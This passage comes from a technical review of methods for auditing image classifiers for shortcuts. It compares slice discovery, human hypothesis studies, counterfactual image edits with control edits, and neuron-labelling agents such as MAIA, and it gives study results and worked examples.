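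CB-SLICE itself reached 0.78 to 0.83 on Waterbirds. It works only on concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as the size of the bird, and then predict the class from those. It groups mistakes by the concepts behind them. Someone has to supply the list of concepts, and the list for Waterbirds already included the background, so this test doesn't show that the method could find a shortcut nobody had thought of.

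One of its findings shows that the name of a slice can leave out part of the cause of the failures. "Land birds over water" is one of the standard failing slices in Waterbirds, yet the classifier got about 80% of those pictures right. In one group of mistakes, it had also misidentified the birds as medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds, so the wrong size and the water together pointed to the wrong class.

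Other names would not help an auditor decide which pictures to collect next. For one group of misclassified portraits of women, Bias-to-Text produced the keyword "native" and Domino produced "man".

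## How often are the failures that people read from slices real?

In the main test, participants described a real failure 73% of the time when they read slices from Domino, 49% of the time with slices from PlaneSpot, and 35% of the time with random mistakes instead of slices. Johnson and colleagues ran the study in 2023 because benchmarks with known failures don't show whether people draw correct conclusions from the slices they see.

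### Fifteen readers and 60 slices

The team trained a small network, ResNet18, to identify which of 91 types of object appear in a COCO photograph. They planted no failures. For five object types (airplane, train, giraffe, skis and broccoli), they counted a mistake whenever the network missed an object that was there. Each type had four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four drawn at random from the missed photographs, for a total of 60.

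The readers were 15 computer-science students with some training in machine learning. Each read 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing the sources. For each slice, they saw 20 photographs with the mistakes outlined in red and described one group on which they thought the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". They also marked the photographs that matched their description and rated how hard the description was to write. The study produced 180 hypotheses, three for each slice.

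To check a hypothesis, the team used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well they matched the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that actually fit. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 points lower than on the 100 photographs that best matched the object's name. The team dropped 44 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 fitting photographs for each, which left 136 to test.

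| Source of the 20 photographs | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fitted the description, average |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |

Only Domino's lead over random mistakes was statistically significant (p < 0.001), and it remained so at every threshold tested from 10 to 40 points. Domino's lead over PlaneSpot narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), and PlaneSpot's lead over random mistakes was far from significant (p = 0.38). Reading Domino's slices is therefore clearly better than looking at random mistakes, though looking at random mistakes is still somewhat useful.

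### How firm is the 73%?

The ranking of the three sources is more reliable than the percentages, which depend heavily on how the team chose the photographs to check. The team also tried two other ways of choosing them.

| Photographs of the described group | Compared with | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best matches to the description | 100 best matches to the object's name | 73% | 49% | 35% |
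| Best matches to the description | All photographs of the object | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Best matches to the description relative to the object's name | All photographs of the object | 89% | 67% | 48% |

The team suspects that CLIP tends to select photographs that show the object clearly. The model recognised 88% of the broccoli in CLIP's top 100 but only 58% of all the broccoli in the test set. Comparing a group's clear photographs with all photographs of the object therefore hides some real gaps, which probably explains the low figures in the second row.

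The third method favours photographs in which the rest of the description stands out, such as the zebras in "a giraffe with zebras", and these may be unusually hard for the model. In a trial with five hypotheses, the model recognised the object in 30% of the matching photographs found by this method, compared with 47% of those found by the first.

The 44 untested hypotheses add more uncertainty. Each source started with 60 hypotheses. The published totals are consistent with 32 correct out of 44 tested for Domino, 20 out of 41 for PlaneSpot and 18 out of 51 for random mistakes, although an appendix lists slightly different group sizes. Domino's share of correct hypotheses would fall to 53% if all its untested hypotheses were wrong and rise to 80% if they were all right.

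The reader may also have already seen some of the checking photographs. The team calls the checking photographs new, but took them from the same test set that the algorithms had searched, and doesn't mention removing the 20 shown to the reader. Suppose a model recognises 80% of a group, the same as for the whole class. If 10 of the 40 checking photographs were mistakes carried over from the slice, measured accuracy would drop to 60%, and a false hypothesis would pass. Random mistakes could be carried over in the same way, so the overlap is a bigger problem for the percentages than for the ranking.

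These findings come from 15 students and one small classifier of everyday photographs. Radiologists reading slices of X-rays might do better because they know what to look for, or they might make different mistakes. Domino and PlaneSpot are also older methods. Newer ones recover more known failures, but that doesn't mean readers would form better hypotheses from their slices. Konforti and colleagues, for example, judge CB-SLICE partly by whether each slice contains only images from one known failing group, a test that involves no readers.

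### Why a tidy slice can mislead

Johnson and colleagues found no sign that a hypothesis about a slice was more likely to be correct when more of the slice's photographs fitted it. Across the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, the correlation between the number of fitting photographs and correctness was only 0.06 (p = 0.60). When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall. About 85 hypotheses are too few to rule out a modest link, but an auditor could not have used coherence to pick out the correct ones.

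A coherent slice can suggest a failure that isn't real. Suppose a model misses 20% of all giraffes. The test set has 100 photographs of giraffes beside a fence, and the model misses 20 of them, so fences make no difference. A slice discovery algorithm returns 20 of the fence photographs, including 15 of the mistakes. The reader sees a fence in every picture and red outlines marking three quarters of them as mistakes, and describes the failure as "giraffes beside a fence".

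| | Photographs | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown in the slice | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Not shown | 80 | 5 | 6% |
| All giraffes beside a fence | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The description is accurate, but the hypothesis is false. The algorithm looked for similar pictures that the model got wrong, and it could find them by selecting only the mistakes from an ordinary group. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this follows naturally from designing the algorithms to return groups with many errors.

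Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, give the general relation between what a slice shows and what is true of the group:

group's error rate = share included × error rate among those included + share left out × error rate among those left out

For the fences, this is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 6.25% = 20%. A slice represents its group fairly if the two error rates in this sum are about equal. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the common assumption that they are doesn't always hold, even when a program sorts images by content alone. There is even less reason to expect similar rates when an algorithm uses the classifier's mistakes to choose the images.

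The problem comes from the usual goal of finding coherent slices with many errors, which Yu and colleagues share. The fence slice would score well on both coherence and errors. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses, and uses a separate tool that tries to collect every example fitting a description before anyone measures the error rate.

### Readers of the same slice disagree

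The three readers all gave the same description for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and all gave different ones for 30%. These figures are generous, because the team counted two descriptions as matching if either of two annotators thought they meant the same thing. The annotators disagreed about 22 of the 48 matching pairs.

The instructions probably caused some of the disagreement. In a pilot study, people who could write freely often named two groups, such as silhouetted giraffes and giraffes with a striped animal. The main study allowed only one, so if a slice mixed two failures, two readers could name different ones and both be right.

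Disagreement between readers can therefore be useful. An audit team could have several people read each slice and test every distinct description. With a single reader, the findings depend a good deal on who that reader is.

### Reading is only part of the work

Participants reported spending 30 to 55 minutes on the study. With 12 slices each, that is about 2.5 to 4.5 minutes per hypothesis, including time spent on the instructions.

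Checking the hypotheses probably took the researchers longer than the 7.5 to 14 hours that the participants spent in total. At five seconds per photograph, looking through 80 candidates for one hypothesis takes almost seven minutes, so 180 hypotheses would take 20 hours.

The researchers also had to write rules for what counted as a match. For "people feeding a giraffe", they required at least one person, and food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth. They based such rules on the photographs the participant had marked as fitting. To avoid bias, they labelled the photographs without knowing which algorithm had produced the slice or which photographs the model had got wrong.

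An auditor can't safely skip testing the hypotheses. Even with Domino, about a quarter of those tested were false alarms, and nothing in the slices showed which ones. Auditors of neuron labels have the same problem when real shortcuts are rare.

### A real gap can have another cause

Confirming a gap doesn't show what causes it. If a model misses broccoli more often when it is on pizza, the cause may be the pizza itself, or it may be that broccoli on pizza is cut smaller.

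Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, separate such explanations by matching. They pair each item in the weak group with the item outside it that is most similar in every other recorded respect, and discard pairs that are too different. Then they average the differences:

matched gap = average of (performance on an item − performance on its closest match)

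Suppose the model's accuracy is 25 points lower for broccoli on pizza than for other broccoli, but only 5 points lower when each piece on pizza is matched with a piece of the same size that isn't. Size would then account for most of the gap, and collecting more pictures of pizza would be a poor way to fix it.

The team tried this on simulated street scenes, using a model that marks which pixels belong to pedestrians. The model did worse on some of the simulator's pedestrian figures than on others. When the team matched for properties such as distance, size and how much of the pedestrian was visible, the figure itself explained the worse performance in only some cases.

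The simulator recorded those properties for all 24,424 pedestrians in the analysis. Ordinary photographs rarely come with such records, and matching can't correct for unrecorded properties.

### Testing a description while writing it

Several participants in Johnson and colleagues' study wanted to see more than the 20 pictures in the slice, and one wanted to look up other pictures to check how good the description was. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) had already introduced a tool for this, AdaVision.

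In AdaVision, the user types a description, such as "banana on kitchen countertop". AdaVision uses CLIP to fetch matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion images with text, and runs the model on them. The user marks some of the results as right, wrong or off-topic. AdaVision then searches for pictures that match the description and resemble the ones the model got wrong. The user can reword the description at any point, and the language model GPT-3 suggests further groups to try.

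Forty people with graduate-level training tested strong vision models in two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, one with the full tool and one with a version that searched by words alone. They had to find groups with at least 8 or 10 failures, depending on the task. With the full tool, 28 of the 40 found at least one such group, and 12 found two or more. With the word-only version, 16 found at least one, and 1 person found two or more.

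In one group, the large vision transformer ViT-H/14 appears to have used a shortcut, often predicting "microwave" for pictures of bananas on kitchen countertops with no microwave.

Counting failures has the same weakness as reading slices. AdaVision searches near earlier mistakes, so a patient user could collect ten failures from a group on which the model usually does well. A second experiment by Gao and colleagues is better evidence. They took five AdaVision descriptions for each of six ImageNet classes, used only the words to search for pictures that users had not already seen, and labelled the first 50 that fitted. They did the same for program-written descriptions of Domino's slices.

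| Source of the description | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |
| Domino, captions built from templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| Class name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |

AdaVision's descriptions held up well. Users had looked only for failures of ViT-H/14, but the groups they found were also hard for ResNet50. Domino's descriptions look much weaker here than in the study by Johnson and colleagues, apparently mainly because a program wrote them. Gao and colleagues excluded 62% of Domino's template captions and 33% of its other captions because they made no sense or left out the class. One excluded caption was "a photo of skiing at sandal".

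Domino also had few errors to sort. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so a model that gets 90% of them right makes about five errors, which Domino had to divide into five slices. At its usual settings the slices contained no errors, so the team had to give errors more weight. One of the resulting captions, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", was coherent, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched it.

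The comparison somewhat favours AdaVision because one of the researchers produced the descriptions for two of the six classes. Some of the groups, such as "toy banana" and "lemon clipart", may also not matter to someone whose model will be used only on ordinary photographs. The tool depends on CLIP and a huge image collection, which the team warns may not be suitable for medical or satellite images.

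Johnson and colleagues propose searching for counterexamples, pictures that fit the description but that the model gets right. In the fence example, a few dozen correctly recognised giraffes beside fences would quickly dispel the suspicion. It would be sensible to search near the mistakes for a hypothesis, then look for counterexamples before believing it.

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) combines slice discovery with interactive testing for object detection models. The tool proposes slices with written explanations, and experts can also define their own slices in words and test them.

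GH-ESD automates more of the testing by checking whether errors become more common as pictures fit a hypothesis better. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the program rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend, even though distance sounded like an obvious difficulty. It could not decide about cars largely hidden by trees because there were too few of them. On their benchmark, this check improved the F1 score by a modest average of 3.7% over a simple cut-off on the error rate.

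### Finding the rest of the group with fewer labels

To measure a group's true error rate, a person must know which pictures belong to it, and labelling them all is slow. Active slice discovery reduces this work by choosing which examples to label. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a model's detection of toxic online comments in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*.

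The program starts with a few examples that a person has marked as inside or outside the slice, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. It then picks another example for the person to mark, adds the answer and retrains the classifier. The best strategies picked the examples the classifier was least certain about.

The team reports competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels. For a slice called "disagree", a small neural network trained on 250 of the 12,504 labels sorted comments with 85.8% accuracy. At five seconds per label, 250 labels take about 20 minutes, and the full set takes more than 17 hours.

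Accuracy can overstate how well a method like this works. If only 20% of the comments belonged to a slice, a program that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time. The amount of labeling saved also varied by slice. A few hundred labels were enough for slices about women or Christians, whose comments tend to share vocabulary, but for "sad" and some other reaction-based slices, fewer than 1,000 labels barely improved accuracy.

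The experiment also covers only part of the auditor's problem. People had defined the slices in advance, and the reported accuracy measures how well the program found the members of each group, not whether the toxicity model fails on that group. The team did not test the method on images.

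## Which failures does each method miss, and can edited images expose them?

Slice discovery misses any shortcut that causes no errors on the available images. A neuron-label audit misses failures for which no single neuron has a useful label. Edited images can expose many failures of both kinds, but only for properties that a person or program selects to edit. A bad edit can also cause an error that the classifier wouldn't make on a real image.

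### A classifier that ignores the animal

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels but uses only the background, predicting "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. An auditor tests it on 1,000 labelled photographs, including ten of cows on sand and ten of camels on grass. The classifier gets only those 20 wrong, so its accuracy is 98%. A good slice discovery method would return those two groups of ten as slices, and anyone who looked at them would soon suspect that the classifier relies on the background.

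If the test set has no cows on sand or camels on grass, the same classifier has 100% accuracy and there are no mistakes to cluster. The auditor could still expose the shortcut by editing each image to give the animal the other background.

| Test set | Accuracy, original photographs | Accuracy, backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 1,000 backgrounds unusual | 98% | 2% |
| No unusual backgrounds | 100% | 0% |

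A test set may contain no exceptions if they are rare. If one photograph in 1,000 has an unusual background, a random test set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such photographs (0.999 to the power of 1,000). The auditor would need about 20,000 labelled photographs to collect 20 mistakes.

A neuron-label audit doesn't need these exceptions, because its exemplars can come from any photographs, labeled or not, including ones of empty deserts and meadows. The auditor would find neurons for sand and grass with large weights, and probably none for humps or horns. But if the exemplars came only from a test set without exceptions, the program might label the sand neuron "camel", just as it might label a drain neuron "collapsed lung".

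Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, similarly asks whether a model recognised a cow's body or the grassland behind it. The thesis explains the logic of edited images with a hiring experiment in which university staff judged applications for a laboratory job that were identical except for the name, John or Jennifer. The staff favoured John, and only the name could explain the preference.

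### When there is no neuron to label

A neuron-label audit can miss failures caused by something the network never learned. Suppose a better cow-or-camel classifier recognises the animals themselves but saw very few night photographs in training. It gets 99% of daytime pictures right and 60% of night pictures. If 30 of the 1,000 test pictures show animals at night, about 12 of its 22 mistakes are night pictures, so slice discovery has a good chance of finding the problem. The neurons might all have sensible labels, such as "fur" and "hump", but an auditor couldn't learn from those labels that the neurons stop responding in the dark.

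*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) describes a network that apparently failed to learn the main subject of its pictures. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Alavi states that AI tools helped design and run the experiments. Alavi trained a small network from scratch to tell cats from dogs, and added four cues to the pictures: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue agreed with the correct answer in 95% of the training pictures.

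The network got 99.2% of ordinary test pictures right, but 0% in its worst group, the combination of cues on which it was least accurate. Alavi then tried to repair the network by retraining it on edited pictures in which the cues no longer predicted the answer. Retraining the whole network raised accuracy in the worst group to 71.3%. Retraining only the last layer raised it to 19.0%, which suggests that the earlier layers had learned very little about cats and dogs. An auditor might find neurons for the tint or the border in such a network, but would have to notice that it had none for the animals.

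The result was different for a network pretrained on ImageNet before learning to classify birds. Retraining its last layer raised worst-group accuracy to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. The network already represented the birds well and had mainly given too much weight to the background and a watermark.

An audit can also miss a feature that the network represents. Suppose sand adds 4 to the "camel" score through 200 neurons that contribute 0.02 each. Switching off any one of them barely changes the score, and "sand" might not appear in any of their labels because each neuron might respond more strongly to something else. Mixtures of neurons, such as neural PCA components, are a better place to look for such a feature.

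The images and the vocabulary also limit which labels a neuron can receive. If the collection used to find exemplars contains no sand, a sand neuron's strongest exemplars might be beige walls, and its label would describe those. If "sand" is not on the list of candidate labels, CLIP-Dissect assigns the nearest alternative. More varied images and a longer list can reduce these problems, but it is hard to know in advance what is missing.

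### How LANCE edits a picture

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier methods for studying only a model's failures, because a shortcut can also lead to correct answers for the wrong reasons. Their program, LANCE, therefore starts from ordinary test pictures, including those the classifier gets right.

It first runs a captioning model, which describes the picture in at least 20 words. A language model then changes one aspect of the caption, which can be the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the type of image (a photograph might become a painting). For a picture of huskies pulling a dog sled, the new caption might mention schnauzers instead. GPT-3.5 wrote the roughly 600 edited captions used to train the language model for this task.

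A filter discards edits that are too close in meaning to the class name, since changing "dog" to "cat" in a dog picture would change the correct answer. It also discards edits that barely differ from the original word.

LANCE then edits the photograph with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Changing one word of a prompt can produce a completely different image, so LANCE first finds settings that make the generator reproduce the original photograph. It then generates the image again with the new caption, reusing some of the generator's internal calculations from the original to preserve the layout.

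How much to reuse depends on the edit, because a new background requires a larger change than a new colour. LANCE tries several settings and uses CLIP to compare two differences:

change in the picture = embedding of the edited picture − embedding of the original picture

change in the caption = embedding of the edited caption − embedding of the original caption

If the image and caption embeddings change in similar directions, the picture has probably changed in the way the caption describes. LANCE also requires the edited picture to match the new caption better than it matches the old one.

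Finally, it runs the classifier on the original and edited pictures, compares the accuracy, and records how much the probability of the correct class changed.

### What LANCE found

The LANCE paper tested its method on 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers were already known to rely heavily on context. To check whether redrawing alone caused mistakes, it also had the generator reproduce the photographs unedited. A simpler version of LANCE used a program to replace a random word in the caption.

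| Classifier | Original | Redrawn without an edit | Random word replaced | LANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

Redrawing the images had almost no effect on accuracy, while LANCE's edits lowered it by 4 to 8 points. Changing the background affected the classifiers' confidence most, followed by changing the type of image.

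To find patterns within a class, the team grouped similar caption edits and looked for groups with a large effect on confidence. ResNet-50 was sensitive to background colour for "howler monkey" and to vehicle type for "seat belt", even where the vehicle was barely visible. For "dog sled", it was sensitive to the dogs' breed. In one example, it recognised a sled pulled by huskies but not the same scene with schnauzers. Slice discovery could not have started from the husky photograph, because the classifier labelled it correctly.

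These findings about single classes rest on few images. The whole test had 781 edited images, or about 52 per class, divided among several kinds of edit. An auditor should check the findings with more images before relying on them.

LANCE also can't find every harmful spurious feature. It keeps the class object in the picture, so it would never produce a picture of a bird feeder without a hummingbird. Pictures like that showed that ImageNet classifiers were using the feeder as a shortcut for recognizing hummingbirds.

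### How much of the drop could come from bad edits?

Prabhu and colleagues checked 500 caption edits by hand and found that 89% made the requested kind of change. Fifteen outside volunteers then rated 50 edited images.

| Question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Does the picture look real? | 4.2 out of 5 |
| Does it show the requested edit? | 3.7 out of 5 |
| Are all the changes relevant to the edit? | 4.5 out of 5 |
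| Is the original class name still plausible? | Yes for 95% |

An error rate of 5% matters when accuracy drops by only 4 to 8 points, although the team considers these results good. In the worst case, the classifier misclassifies every picture with an implausible class name. ResNet-50's accuracy on the other 95% would then be 77.9% (74.0 divided by 0.95), and its drop would shrink from 5.8 points to 2.0. ConvNeXt's drop would disappear, while CLIP's would still be 5.4 points. The true effect of bad edits is probably smaller, and 50 pictures are too few to measure it well.

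The images regenerated without an edit show that the generator can reproduce a photograph, but they don't show that it can edit one without causing unintended changes.

Results for background edits warrant the most caution. These edits had the largest effect on confidence but the lowest rating for showing the requested edit (3.3), partly because the generator sometimes altered the wrong region.

### Turning a change up gradually

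In LANCE, an edit is either present or absent. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, vary its strength instead. They train a small add-on for the image generator, called a slider, for each combination of class and change:

generator used = original generator + strength × slider

At slider strength 0, the generator draws an ordinary picture of the class. Higher strengths add more snow, for example, or make the picture more like a cartoon. The slider stays off in the early steps, when the generator sets the layout, so the object keeps roughly the same shape.

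The benchmark covers 14 changes in weather and style for 100 ImageNet classes, with about 192,000 pictures in all. The team used it to test more than 40 classifiers. For each picture, they recorded the failure point, the lowest strength of the change at which the classifier gives a wrong answer.

Failures increased gradually as the snow edit got stronger, but many classifiers failed abruptly when the cartoon edit reached a strength of about 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have started to predict "comic book", which is also an ImageNet class. The ranking of classifiers sometimes depended on the edit's strength. For paintings, an ordinary vision transformer did better than its rivals at low strength and worse at high strength, so a test at one strength could have favoured the wrong model.

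These tests measure robustness in general. A classifier may fail in heavy fog because the fog hides the object, so the failure doesn't show that the classifier relied on clear skies. The night photographs have the same limitation. An auditor can expose the weakness by darkening daytime pictures, but the drop in accuracy won't show whether the classifier used daylight as a cue or never learned to recognize camels in low light.

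### Edits that go wrong

An edit can cause a false alarm by damaging the object or changing more than intended. It can also fail to make the intended change and so hide a real shortcut.

LANCE produced several unintended changes. Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also altered the person's apparent gender and made them muscular, and changing "people" to "athletes" altered their apparent race. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) explains that text-prompted image generators learn correlations from their training images rather than causal relationships, so even a small edit can also change correlated features. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of editors that change hair colour and gender together.

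Edited images can mislead an audit because the editor may have learned the same correlations as the classifier. If the editor has mostly seen camels on sand, it might make a cow look slightly more like a camel when it adds sand. The auditor would then attribute the whole change in the prediction to the background.

Alavi used an image generator to change suspected cues in three sets of composite pictures, and the main problem was failed edits. At most 0.3% of the edits damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background. If 30% of the edits changed the background for the cow-or-camel classifier, its accuracy would fall from 100% to 70% instead of to 0%, and the auditor would greatly underestimate its reliance on the background.

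### Filters and their mistakes

Most automatic tests filter their images, but the filter can be wrong too. In another of Alavi's experiments, a network learned to make edits that changed a classifier's answer, and CLIP was meant to reject edits that destroyed the object. The network learned to paint over the animals, and CLIP accepted 79% of the damaging edits to cats and dogs and 92% of those to birds. CLIP also relied on some of the same shortcuts, which made it unreliable for checking whether the animal was still there.

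A strict filter may instead discard pictures that are difficult but correct. Dünkel and colleagues compared two filters on pictures that people had already labelled.

| Filter | Bad pictures removed | Good pictures wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP compares picture and text | 90% | 36% |
| Also compares the picture with its unedited version | 88% | 12% |

The pictures that the CLIP filter wrongly removed were often the hard ones, so the classifier looked more robust than it was. A user study found that about 1% of the pictures that passed the better filter no longer showed the class.

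Other filters check the edit more directly. *SafetyPairs* (2025) has a language model write roughly five yes-or-no questions for each edit. The questions cover both what should have changed and what should have stayed the same, and the edited image has to pass them all. For a cow moved to the desert, they might include "Is there sand?" and "Is there a cow?". *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) marks the region the edit should affect, then requires enough change inside it and very little outside.

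At five seconds per picture, a person can check 50 edits in about four minutes. Alavi inspected that many accepted edits of each kind. If all 50 are sound, the true share of bad edits is below 5.8% with 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/50)). This check guards well against gross errors, but a 5.8% limit is too loose for a test like LANCE, where the whole effect was about that size.

### Control edits

A filter can't measure how much a classifier reacts to the editing itself. For this, the auditor needs a control edit, which uses the same tool on the same picture but leaves the suspected cue in place. Wang and Lu call it a sham edit. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) builds it into the definition of reliance:

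reliance = error rate after a misleading edit − error rate after a matched control edit

Suppose the auditor replaces the grass behind each cow with sand, and the classifier gets every picture wrong. As a control, the auditor pastes in grass from a different field, and the classifier gets 5% wrong. The classifier's reliance on the type of ground is 95 percentage points, which is the 100% error rate with sand minus the 5% that any new background would cause.

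The control has to match the edit closely. To test whether a model relies on written words in a picture, *Shift-Reliance Alignment* pastes in the word for an object that isn't there. Its control pastes in the word for an object that is. *HullProbe* (2026), a test for ship classifiers, replaces a part such as the hull with the same part from a ship of another class. Its control uses the part from a ship of the same class, so any clumsy joins affect both the edited and control images.

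This correction matters more in some studies than in others. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* found that control edits changed the answers of two models about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), the editor redrew 500 pictures with an instruction to change nothing. On a scale from 0 to 1, this moved one model's answers by 0.035 on average, compared with about 0.096 when the editor removed an object. Redrawing could therefore account for more than a third of the raw effect. Both papers tested models that answer questions about pictures, so the figures may differ for ordinary classifiers.

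An unsuitable control can produce false alarms. In Alavi's experiments, when the control was a simple change to the pixels, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 harmless edits, such as swapping in another background of the same type, as shortcuts. Using the harmless edits as the control eliminated these false alarms and kept all the original findings. Alavi added this control after seeing the problem, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

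Medical images need stricter controls because a disease can leave signs outside the erased area. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) recommends one control edit of the same shape, made with the same tool, and another in a ring around the lesion. It also criticises earlier tests for not having doctors check whether every sign of the disease is gone, without knowing which images were edited.

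### Building the test from real photographs

An auditor can avoid generated content by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto other photographs. Li (2026) tested 40 ImageNet classifiers this way in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, using eight kinds of animal and vehicle and eight kinds of background.

Half of the classifiers were used to find difficult combinations. Their average accuracy was 4 points lower for airplanes on clouds than for airplanes on plain grey, and 51 points lower for airplanes on buildings. Ordinary sky also lowered accuracy slightly. Buildings therefore interfere with recognition, but these results don't show that the classifiers need sky to recognise an airplane.

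Li then gave each kind of object a different background and looked for the pairing with the largest total drop in accuracy. The worst of 40,320 possible pairings will look worse than it really is, just as a slice chosen for its errors does, so Li tested it on the other half of the classifiers with 1,600 new photographs. Accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% for random pairings of the same objects and backgrounds. Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of the difference.

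Tests that paste objects into photographs need a control for the effect of pasting itself. Li pasted each object back onto its original photograph and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers, out of 800, changed by more than 8. On the new photographs, 6 of the 20 held-out classifiers failed this check, so even careful pasting noticeably affects some classifiers.

Unedited photographs avoid this problem but make it harder to change one thing at a time. Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated weather with OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs sorted by condition. A ResNet-50 did worse on the real photographs, which the team suspects also differed in quality, size and noise. The generated weather may also have been milder. For the cow-or-camel classifier, it would be sensible to swap the backgrounds first, then confirm the result with a few dozen real photographs of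 cows on beaches.

### Who decides what to change?

LANCE can change only what its captions describe or what the language model adds. A caption might leave out a faint watermark, for example, and Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that some visual changes are hard to put into words. Dünkel and colleagues chose their 14 changes by hand, mostly from two earlier benchmarks.

Alavi's program suggests edits based on the classifier's behaviour. It compares images the classifier gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with those it gets right most confidently. One model captions both groups, CLIP measures which concepts differ, and a language model turns the differences into possible edits. The program then makes each edit and measures how much the class scores change.

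This process suggested both shortcuts planted in a set of bird photographs, the background and the watermark. In one run, it suggested the watermark only after retraining had removed the reliance on the background, so a stronger shortcut can hide a weaker one. The image generator never successfully edited the watermark. The successful tests instead used ready-made edits for the planted shortcuts. The language model only had to pick the right ones, which is much easier than inventing a new test.

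A test can also miss individual cues when a classifier uses several, because the remaining cues can keep its answer the same. Suppose eight cues each contribute 3 to the correct class's lead and the animal itself contributes 1, for a total of 25. Reversing one cue turns its +3 into −3, which reduces the lead to 19 but doesn't change the answer. The auditor would have to reverse five cues at once to change it. When Alavi gave a classifier eight such cues, a test that counted changed answers found nothing in 3 of 5 runs, while a test that measured changes in the scores found all eight.

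Alavi also tried working without a list, using the network that learned to make its own edits. Even with a perfect filter, the network found almost nothing useful and never swapped a whole background. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) also works without a fixed list. It writes its own hypotheses and revises them after each experiment.

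Mistakes can suggest an edit only if the classifier makes some. For the cow-or-camel classifier with 100% accuracy, Alavi's program would have to rely on pictures with low confidence or pictures that two trained copies disagree about. If both copies used the background with full confidence, there would be no such pictures. A neuron labelled "sand" would still put the background on the list.

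## What happens when the methods are tried on the same models?

No published study appears to run a neuron-label audit and slice discovery on the same classifiers and compare what they find. A fair comparison would need classifiers with known shortcuts, the same set of images for both methods, and people who don't know the shortcuts in advance. A few studies meet some of these conditions, but none includes a method that clusters a classifier's errors.

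### Choosing neurons by experiment

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, measured how much neuron descriptions help against a shortcut. Their agent, MAIA, uses GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images, to plan and run experiments on another network. It writes short programs that can fetch the 15 ImageNet pictures that most activate a neuron, generate or edit pictures, and measure the neuron's response. MAIA keeps experimenting until it can describe the neuron, whereas MILAN only describes a fixed set of exemplars.

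The team used a small network, ResNet-18, trained on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds. In the training pictures, each breed tends to appear with a particular background type. The test pictures pair breeds and backgrounds differently, so a network that relies on the background does worse on them.

The network has 512 neurons in its last hidden layer. The team picked the 50 most informative by fitting new output weights with a penalty on their size, which pushes most weights to zero. MAIA then experimented on each of the 50 and kept 22 that seemed to respond to a single breed whatever else was in the picture. The team then fitted output weights to those 22 neurons, using pictures in which breed and background were still correlated.

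| Neurons used | Pictures used to choose and fit | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 (original network) | Unbalanced | 73.1% |
| 50 chosen by the penalty | Unbalanced | 77.9% |
| 22 of those 50, chosen at random | Unbalanced | 70.5% |
| 22 chosen by the penalty | Unbalanced | 75.7% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | Unbalanced | 83.7% |
| 147 chosen by the penalty | Balanced | 83.0% |
| 22 chosen by the penalty | Balanced | 86.5% |

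With the same pictures and the same number of neurons, the neurons MAIA selected performed 8 points better than those selected using the penalty. MAIA's experiments therefore supplied information that could not be obtained by applying the penalty to the unbalanced pictures.

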